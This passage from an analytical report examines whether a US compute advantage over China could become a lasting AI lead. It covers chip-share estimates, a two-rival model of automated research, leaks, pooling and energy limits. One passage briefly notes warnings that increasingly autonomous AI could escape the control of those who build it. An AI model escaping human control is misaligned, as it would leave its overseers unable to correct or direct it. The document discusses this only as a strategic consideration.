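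Cunningham and colleagues report that METR has done something similar on a small scale. Its agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. At first, the agents found improvements more cheaply than people did, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more. The agents' curve comes from a single run. The spending also covered both the agents' running costs and their experiments, so the test can't show which of the two ran into diminishing returns. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same NanoGPT problem for a fixed period, to find the point where additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. To measure σ as well, researchers could hold the compute for experiments constant in some groups and increase it in others.

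Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree, so a different test is needed to measure how well small experiments predict large runs. A developer could try several dozen proposed changes to a model, each at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size. People and AI agents would use the small results to predict which changes help at full size, and the developer would then check the predictions. If the smallest tests predicted almost as well as the largest, a lab could do good research with little compute.

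The developer would have to repeat the test as its models grew. A fixed shortcut, such as always learning enough from a run a thousandth of the full size, reduces the compute each experiment needs, but that amount still rises as frontier training runs grow. For research to keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, each generation of AI would have to be better than the last at extrapolating from small runs. Testing dozens of changes separately at full size would be too expensive for anyone, but a developer could test them in combination during large training runs it already planned to do.

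## How a compute advantage could become a lasting lead

A country with more chips can do more AI research this year, but its lead will last only if it gains new advantages from that research faster than its rival can copy them or get more chips. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both argue that the United States can stay ahead, but they disagree about whether its lead in chips would also give it a lead in methods.

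### The case in "Why America Wins"

The AI Futures Project wrote *Why America Wins* in 2025 for readers who thought its AI 2027 scenario underestimated China. In the scenario, China steals American methods and even finished models, but it stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never fully closes the gap.

The argument starts with each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips. For 2024, the group estimated 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even if smuggling continued and Chinese factories expanded, because the best chips come from TSMC, which depends on equipment from the US and its allies. It also estimated that export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

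In the scenario, a fivefold advantage in chips gives the United States a lead of only a few months because each country's chips are split among companies. Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and puts two-thirds of them, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national project. American companies stay separate, but the largest grows to 15% or 20%, so the leading American project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

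The group considers this a cautious assumption, since China might pool its chips more slowly or not at all. Patel's August 2026 estimates for the leading Chinese labs showed no sign of a national project. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It estimates that China has enough chips for one lab to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly runs several times larger. But by 2030, a single frontier model could require millions of chips.

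The next premise is that secrets leak, because companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and learn from each other's models, and some of them spy. The AI Futures Project therefore concludes that China can't get far enough ahead in algorithms to make up for its lack of chips. Leaks also limit any American lead in algorithms, so the United States would have to rely mainly on its chips. Strict security could reduce the leaks, but the group expects many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without phones.

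The group doubts that China would have more talent, because the United States recruits from all over the world. Even if China did, the group thinks compute would matter far more than talent.

Finally, the argument depends on the decisive period coming early. The group expected it in 2027 and 2028, before China could make enough good chips. The group thought China might make significant numbers of them in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls was mediocre. Strict enforcement that also covered manufacturing equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. China also builds power plants faster than the US, which helps it more the longer the contest lasts. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion happened in the 2030s.

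In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median forecasts were later. By July 2026 the group was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By the reasoning in *Why America Wins*, the United States would probably lose much of its advantage in chips during a delay that long. The proposal allows for some of this loss, since it would also spread power across more companies and countries. The group had already written in 2025 that it would rather see the United States and China stop racing.

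### Anthropic's claim that the lead compounds

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 paper *2028* that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which let it do more with the same compute. AI that does research would speed up this loop. The paper concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US has tightened export controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't have models comparable to the best American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper doesn't show the basis for the 12-to-24-month estimate.

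Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. Fewer chips for Chinese labs would weaken competitors that sell cheaper models, rules against distillation would protect Claude from imitation, and government support for exports would help Anthropic find customers abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It acknowledges that some people who make this argument sincerely believe it. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument carefully, but doesn't make the argument wrong.

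The American lead in compute hasn't compounded much so far, which is a better reason for doubt. Anthropic itself estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead. It attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation, and expects the lead to grow once the US closes these channels. If the AI Futures Project is right that methods also spread through papers, conversations and job changes, closing the channels Anthropic lists would not be enough to keep an algorithmic lead.

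### A model with two rivals

A simple model can illustrate how much a compute advantage is worth before and after automation. Its values are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and its results are not a forecast. The model applies Whitfill and Wu's equation for software progress, with σ equal to 1, to two rivals that start with equally good software and equally large staffs. The leader has 16 times as much compute of every kind, roughly the American advantage over China according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. For now, the model assumes that both stocks of chips are fixed and that nothing leaks between the rivals.

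As long as people do the research, extra chips only allow more experiments. A leader with 16 times the follower's compute then improves its software 16^(γλ) times as fast, where γ is the weight of compute in research and λ is how strongly progress responds to effort. If both are 0.5, the leader's software improves 16^0.25 = 2 times as fast.

Once AI does the research, chips run the researchers as well as the experiments. The leader has 16 times as many of both, so it improves 16^λ = 4 times as fast as its rival. Automation has doubled its speed advantage with the same number of chips.

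The fourfold advantage doesn't depend on how easily more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, because the leader has 16 times as many of both. It does depend on λ, and would be sixteenfold if λ were 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5.

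What happens next depends on p = φ + (1−γ)λ, where φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. After automation, each rival's software quality A improves in proportion to A^p, because better software also means more AI researchers. There are three possible outcomes:

- If p is below 1, both rivals' growth rates fall over time. The ratio of their software quality settles at 16^(λ/(1−p)).
- If p is exactly 1, both grow exponentially, but the leader's growth rate is four times as high. The ratio grows without limit.
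- If p is above 1, both have an explosion, meaning that software quality in the model becomes infinite on a certain date. The follower takes 16^λ times as long to get there, which is four times as long in this example.

The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be than the follower's. It assumes that the follower's software would improve by 50% in the first year if it kept its starting pace, and that the leader starts at four times that pace.

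| Time since automation | p = 0.75 (r = 1) | p = 1 (r = 2) | p = 1.1 (r = 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 5.6 times |
| 3 years | 11 times | 90 times | 1,900 times |
| 10 years | 51 times | 3.3 million times | Leader's explosion came in year 5 |
| Long run | 256 times | No limit | Follower's explosion comes in year 20 |

The software advantage multiplies the chip advantage. A leader with 16 times the chips and software 11 times as good could run 176 times as many AI researchers as its rival.

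The right-hand column is the least likely of the three. With these weights, an explosion requires r, the returns to research effort, to be above 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were 1.2 to 1.9, though all of their ranges extended past 2. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion for any plausible value of φ, but the leader keeps a large advantage. The ratio of software quality then settles at 16^r, or 16 if r is 1.

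Even when the ratio settles, the follower can keep falling further behind in time. In every column, the follower takes four times as long as the leader to reach any given level. After three years, it has reached the level the leader reached after nine months, so it is 27 months behind. The gap grows by nine months a year until the leader's explosion or, if there isn't one, indefinitely.

### What would shorten the lead

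#### More chips on both sides

The gap in time stops growing if both rivals keep adding chips at the same rate. It settles at the time it takes the follower to increase its compute 16-fold, whatever the values of γ and λ, as long as there is no explosion. Epoch AI found that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a 16-fold increase takes about 2.9 years. For Parrack's two labs, which have a compute ratio of 3.5, the gap settles at about 16 months.

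That is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, similarly equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. In this version of the model, the gap depends only on the compute ratio and on how fast compute grows, so automation doesn't change its length but does make each month of it worth more.

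Growth in compute also brings the follower's explosion closer. Suppose p is above 1 and the leader's explosion comes after one year. The follower's would come after four years if both stocks of chips stayed fixed, but after a little over two and a half years if both grew 2.6-fold a year.

#### Ideas that leak after a delay

Leaks change the result much more. If every improvement reaches the follower six months after the leader finds it, the follower is never more than six months behind, however many chips the leader has.

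How much those six months matter depends on p. With p at 0.75, the leader's software in year ten would be about 19% better than the follower's, instead of 51 times as good. With p at 1, it would be at most 2.7 times as good, however long the contest lasted. With p at 1.1, the follower's explosion would come six months after the leader's instead of 15 years after, but the leader would have an enormous advantage during those months.

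Leaks seem to shorten the real gap considerably. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow America closely. Chips and all other factors would then account for a gap of a little over a year, which is less than the model predicts for a ratio of 16 but close to its prediction for a ratio of 3.5.

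Automation might also reduce the leaks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human needs to know the important secrets, so spies have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects a country well into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. This would matter most if p were 1 or more, because copying would largely stop just as each month of lead became more valuable. But it requires a lab with almost no people doing research, and even that lab would reveal something through any model it sold. Parrack considers the current American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing a finished model.

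#### A ceiling on software gains

Software can't keep improving forever on the same chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a factor of between 1 million and 10 quadrillion) after AI research is fully automated. Its simulations, which hold compute constant, give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress within one year.

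The leader would reach the ceiling first, and its software would stop improving while the follower caught up. With p at 1 and a ceiling a million times above the starting point, the leader in the table would arrive after about 7 years and the follower after 28. Their software would then be equally good, and the leader would be ahead only in chips. But it would have had 21 years to use its better software to build more and better hardware, so the ceiling wouldn't necessarily end its lead.

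#### A head start or a pooled effort

A follower can also start automating earlier. If the leader's explosion takes one year from the start of automation, the follower needs a head start of more than three years to get there first. If it takes three months, a head start of nine months is enough. The faster the explosion, the more each side's start date matters relative to its number of chips. A leader could fall behind this way by delaying automation for safety reasons or by failing to notice how far its rival had got.

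China can reduce the compute ratio by pooling its chips. If the leading American company has a quarter of American compute and China pools two-thirds of its own, a national ratio of 16 becomes 6 between the two projects. The leader's research is then about 2.4 times as fast, instead of 4. With the older compute shares in *Why America Wins*, the leader would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. If its intelligence explosion took a year, China's would finish about three to five months later, which is close to the three-to-six-month gap in the scenario.

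Pooling has diminishing returns because larger teams duplicate more work. With λ at 0.5, four equal labs that merge do research twice as fast as each did alone. American companies could also merge their efforts, but they are competitors, and China's government probably has more power to force a merger.

#### Progress that takes time whatever the chips

Chips may also matter less for speed than the model assumes. Some experiments have to wait for earlier results, and Ord argues that there may be a minimum time between AI generations. If each generation took at least three months no matter how many chips were used, both rivals could produce four generations a year. A follower that started six months behind would stay two generations behind.

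In the model, this is like a λ near zero. With λ at 0.1, a 16-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.3 times as fast. A lab can work around some of the delay. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a version in which developers spend part of their software gains on shorter training runs, which leaves less for making each model more capable. A lab with more chips could also improve its models more in each generation, so two labs that produce new generations equally often might not progress equally fast.

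### Whether better models make a country more powerful

A country could have the best AI models for years without becoming richer or militarily stronger than its rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing tacitly assumes that some AI technology would give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. Aschenbrenner states this assumption openly in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons.

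Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a lead in models is enough. He agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An army that wants AI-driven drones still needs minerals, factories, trained units and a way to get the drones to the battlefield. A lead that disappears with the next model release may not change what either country can do to the other.

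He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the government that builds them. If they don't, the country that builds them first may gain nothing from its lead.

Bauschard's objection resembles what others describe as China's strategy. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the US is betting that frontier capability will produce an unassailable advantage, while China is betting on adoption at scale and on building AI into physical systems. Astral Codex Ten calls China's plan "fast follow". Under this plan, China accepts that its models will be one or two years behind while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. Meanwhile, it puts its weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting, where it can use its strength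 in manufacturing.

Whether fast follow makes sense depends on how much AI improves in those one or two years. If progress stays gradual, a slightly older model in thousands of factories may well be worth more than the newest one in a data centre. But if American models become superintelligent while Chinese ones are still approaching that level, the robots and drones may not help much. Astral Codex Ten suspects that Chinese leaders accept the gap because they don't really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important area of competition, but accepts that faster adoption of slightly weaker AI could outweigh a deficit in intelligence.

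Cyberattacks are the clearest case where a better model could help immediately, because they need no new factories. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that if the best models could hack any system defended by a weaker one, the balance of power would shift decisively. The victim could not hack back, because the attacker's better AI would also protect the attacker. AI might equally find and fix the vulnerabilities first, which would make cyberwarfare less important. Bauschard accepts that such a gap would be a serious advantage, but he wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to show that the lead would produce such a gap and that the gap would last.

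More compute can also help a country whose models are no better than its rival's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can match individual American models but can't deploy AI as widely or explore as many approaches. Parrack estimates that with equally good models and nine times the compute, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. The AI workers could write software, defend networks or plan logistics, but they would still depend on factories and machines for anything physical.

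A lasting economic advantage would therefore require more than chips. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that economies keep the same relative sizes if they all grow at the same exponential rate, but the largest pulls further ahead if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. However, countries that trade with each other grow more or less as one economy, so a country or bloc would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter alone and more than half together with its allies.

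Forethought considers the strongest objection to a lasting lead to be that other countries would copy the leader's technology. AI that designs new machines needs workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, for example, German manufacturers, who would then build the new machines and learn how they work. Washington could ban such sales, but the United States would give up a lot of revenue and might lose customers to China. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

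Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tried to include copying, deployment and investment in one simulation. It follows two blocs for 20 years and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. The early lead faded in about 20% of 4,000 runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and 96% of those runs involved a self-reinforcing technology lead, as in an intelligence explosion.

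These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are. The simulation drew the strength of the feedback from a technology lead to its own growth uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs assumed that the lead would reinforce itself. It also assumed that AI can do all human work and can be reliably controlled. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to which mechanisms matter, and some are harder for a follower to resist than others. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, a strong effort to slow the leader's technology and hardware growth prevented the extreme outcome in only 12% of runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of the others.

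In most of the extreme cases without an explosion, income from AI paid for more hardware, which allowed more use of AI and so brought in more income. A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it such an advantage without the best models. China would still need enough chips to run AI throughout its economy, so export controls could hold back this strategy as well.

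## How much compute each country and company has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 14%, mainly because they include different sets of chips. The lowest estimate includes only chips that Chinese companies bought openly. The highest estimates also include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What the estimates of China's compute count

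Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by then, so the Chinese share was equivalent to a little over 1 million.

Smuggling probably increased China's compute by more than half. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That brings China's total to about 1.7 million. Rented chips added roughly another million, based on ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate that they made up more than a third of China's compute. With them, China had about 2.7 million H100e, or 13% to 14% of the world total.

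ChinaTalk itself arrived at 2.8 million twice, by different methods. The first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from every source and gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The second part starts from what China uses AI for:

1. Chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and other services need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
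2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000 installed chips.
3. Training takes another 128,000 or so, for a total of about 560,000.
4. Only about 20% of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment, so the full stock is five times as large, or 2.8 million.

The two analysts compared results only after they had finished, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the last step multiplies everything by five, based on a guess that the share is 20%. ChinaTalk considers any share from 10% to 30% plausible. A 10% share would give an estimate of 5.6 million, and a 30% share would give 1.9 million.

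China's stock has grown since then. IFP estimates it at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, ServerNews reports. The 2026 figure includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100e of rented compute. Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of the total, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Without the smuggled chips and rented compute, China would have about 2.7 million H100e.

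IFP's total is compatible with Epoch AI's import-based estimate that China has about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022. It looks much higher because it includes rented chips, while Epoch AI's import data cover only chips that ended up in China. Epoch AI put worldwide sales at about 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, to about 42 million, IFP's figure without rented chips, 3.6 million, would be about 9% of the world total.

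ChinaTalk's newer model, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026), implies a larger total for China of around 6 million H100e. It estimates that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100e, a fifth of the country's compute.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | China's compute | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Chips bought openly by Chinese companies | About 1 million H100e | 5% |
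| The same plus smuggling | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips as well | About 1.7 million | 8–9% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Everything, including rental | 2.8 million | 14% |
| Epoch AI, by location | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips that ended up in China | No total | About 10% |
| IFP | 2026 | Everything, including rental | 4.6 million | 11% |
| ChinaTalk, implied | November 2026 | Everything, including rental | About 6 million | 14% |

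Chinese officials use another unit, the exaflop, which is a billion billion calculations per second. They put China's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). These totals depend on how precise the calculations are. An earlier total of 1,882 exaflops would be only 120 to 230 under the more demanding standard used to rank supercomputers, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026).

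An H100 performs about a thousand trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the official statistics use that format, 2,592 exaflops equal about 2.6 million H100e, close to IFP's total excluding smuggled and rented chips. The match may be partly luck, since the format is an assumption.

All the H100e totals probably understate China's capacity to run AI agents. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before April 2025, but these count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The H20 does have a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise ChinaTalk's April total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million H100e.

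### Seven times as much compute, or sixteen

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China according to Epoch AI's import shares, and about 16 times as much according to IFP. IFP's ratio can't describe total stocks, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100e is 74 million H100e, far more than the whole world had. ServerNews reports the ratio as an advantage in training compute, but 80,000 Hours presents it as a ratio of computing power in general.

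The gap in training compute could well be larger than the gap in total compute, because many Chinese chips are too weak or too scattered to train a frontier model. ChinaTalk's November figures imply that only about 3.6 million of China's 6 million H100e are suitable. If every American chip were suitable, a US lead of 7 to 1 in total compute would be a lead of about 12 to 1 in training compute.

Automated research uses both kinds of compute, so the right ratio is probably between 7 and 16. In the model, where both rivals' compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a ratio of 16 leads to a lasting gap of 2.9 years, and a ratio of 7 leads to one of about two years.

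The choice of ratio can also affect policy. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. If America has 7 times as much compute as China, China is already over the cap with 14%. If America has 16 times as much, China has about 6% and could keep buying.

The American share of new compute was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch AI's data. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

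*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, projects how the ratio might change. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use. This comparison probably understates the American lead a little, since American companies also have data centres abroad.

| US policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
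|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets China rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Washington enforces strict controls on chips and rental | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks the most likely American policy is a muddled one, somewhere between strict and loose controls. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as American policy, since strict controls with fast growth in Chinese production give the same ratio of American to Chinese compute as loose controls with slow growth.

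China's official forecast puts AI compute at nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030, about four times the 2026 level, with 85% of it used for running models. At the recent worldwide pace, a fourfold increase would take about a year and a half rather than four years.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, more than IFP's estimate for all of China in 2026.

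A developer's research depends on the chips it can use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so neither developer appears among the large owners. Google is a large owner, but it says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Some of the rest runs advertising and search, and Google DeepMind probably gets slightly less than half of the total.

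| Developer | Compute it could use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million H100e | Slightly less than half of Google's installed chips, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Electrical capacity, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Known sites and a rival's memo, end of 2025 |
| Meta's AI lab | Roughly 1 million | Half of Meta's own chips, end of 2025 |
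| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 600,000 to 700,000 | Known data centres, end of 2025 |
| A leading Chinese lab other than ByteDance | At most 90,000 to 180,000 | Patel's 100 to 200 megawatts, August 2026 |
| Z.ai | About 12,000 for research and development | Yearly spending at $2 per H100-hour |
| MiniMax | About 8,000 for research and development | Yearly spending at $2 per H100-hour |

The Chinese figures are much rougher than the American ones. The range for a leading lab assumes that its chips are as efficient as OpenAI's, so a lab that relies on Huawei's chips would have less compute. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are based on spending in 2024 and 2025, and both companies have probably grown a lot since then. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025, but there is no similar number for Moonshot.

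ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese developer. DayOne runs the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of China's rented chips are, and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance and Alibaba asked the US government for permission to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. The government returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have given the two companies about as much additional compute as all of China was renting.

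New American controls on rented chips, issued in November 2026, are likely to widen the gap between Chinese companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have profitable businesses and priority access to the best Chinese-made chips, and are believed to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and have to keep releasing new models to attract investors. Even Tencent will train its Hunyuan models more slowly, its president has told analysts.

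American developers' compute has grown quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of the year. Anthropic has rented one of SpaceX's two big data centres in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and part of the other, Colossus 2. SpaceX planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e.

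Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the Horinger centre at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 therefore had roughly 1.15 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, a quarter of IFP's estimate for all of China.

### Capital spending

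The gap in spending is about as large as the gap in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that capital spending in 2026 will be $764 billion for the five American companies and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of 7.5. These sums include buildings and other equipment as well as chips. They leave out some of China's spending on AI, because when ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, someone else pays to build the data centre.

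A dollar also buys less compute in China. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that export controls make compute 60% more expensive there. If that is right, China's $102 billion buys as much compute as $64 billion would in the United States, and the effective US-to-China ratio is about 12 to 1.

China's spending is growing slightly faster, by more than 80% a year compared with about 76% for the American companies. At those rates, the spending ratio would hardly change for years. Chinese model developers would also struggle to pay for a faster expansion themselves, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

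American spending can't keep growing this quickly indefinitely. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue much longer at the current pace unless AI starts to speed up the whole economy. If American spending levels off first, China could close some of the gap just by continuing to spend.

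### What pooling would take

ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. By that estimate, China could have matched OpenAI by putting about 61% of its compute, or 1.7 million H100e, into one project. That may no longer be possible by the end of 2026. OpenAI would have 4.5 million H100e if it reached 5 gigawatts at its 2025 ratio of 900 H100e per megawatt, or about 6.8 million if its compute quadrupled in 2026, as it did on average in the two years before.

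| China's total compute | Share needed to match 4.5 million H100e | Share needed to match 6.8 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 million (IFP) | 98% | 148% |
| 6 million (implied by ChinaTalk) | 75% | 113% |

China couldn't pool all of its compute. A fifth or more of it is in other countries, where the Chinese government can't seize chips. Another fifth is smuggled, and its owners have reasons to hide it. Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers.

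China's best AI project could gain more from pooling part of the country's compute than from doubling the national stock of chips. If China pooled two-thirds of its compute, as it does in AI 2027, the project would have about 3.1 million H100e by IFP's count. OpenAI would have 1.5 to 2.2 times as much, close to the ratio the AI Futures Project assumed in 2025. Without pooling, OpenAI would have at least 25 times as much as a Chinese lab with 180,000 H100e. In the model with two rivals, where research speed grows with the square root of compute, OpenAI would work about five times as fast as that lab but only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the pooled project.

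There is some evidence that China is coordinating its computing power, but none that it is running a single national project. China is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool resources across public and private data centres, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that a top-level meeting in April 2026 called for faster construction of computing infrastructure. The national network can help companies find spare chips, but it is hard to split one large training run across distant sites, and China's 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each are spread over many regions.

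RAND also found that Beijing's industrial policy had allocated chips to companies inefficiently. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their compute more than any American lab has, which is difficult when they compete so fiercely. Alibaba's response to the November controls is consistent with this. It plans to train more of its models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head and has not announced any plan to share hardware with rivals.

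American compute is becoming more concentrated without government help. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which would give them 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI expects chip production and money to run short at some point. But as long as the trend lasts, China would have to pool a larger share of its chips every year to keep up.

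### Where electricity is a limit

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by linking four or ten times as many, because energy there is practically free.

Horinger can draw 286 megawatts, so at full capacity it would have about 280 H100 equivalents per megawatt, less than a third of OpenAI's 900. Less efficient chips are still affordable because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one megawatt for a year costs about $700,000, while Patel puts the full yearly cost of a megawatt of compute at $10 million to $15 million. Tripling the electricity bill would raise the total by roughly 9% to 14%.

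China also has plenty of electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. Even if all 3.6 million H100e inside China were as inefficient as those in Horinger, they would need about 13 gigawatts. American data centres of all kinds were expected to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

China doesn't have four or ten times as many chips to link, so Huang's argument fails. Qian argues more generally in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

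In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan disagrees with Qian and expects energy to decide the contest. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. By his estimate, the Huawei chips made since the start of 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. But that estimate supports Qian's view better than his own, because it means Chinese AI chips are far scarcer than the power to run them.

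A shortage of electricity can keep companies in the United States from using chips they could otherwise buy. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028, according to Heffernan. At 900 H100e per megawatt, that much power could run 44 million H100e, slightly more than the world's stock in autumn 2026. The loss would probably be smaller, since companies can build data centres abroad or generate their own power. The AI Futures Project didn't expect energy to be a big obstacle for the United States in 2027 or 2028, but a shortage as large as Morgan Stanley expects could considerably slow the growth of the American lead. It would not give China more chips, provided that export controls kept the surplus from going there.

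## How many AI chips China can make

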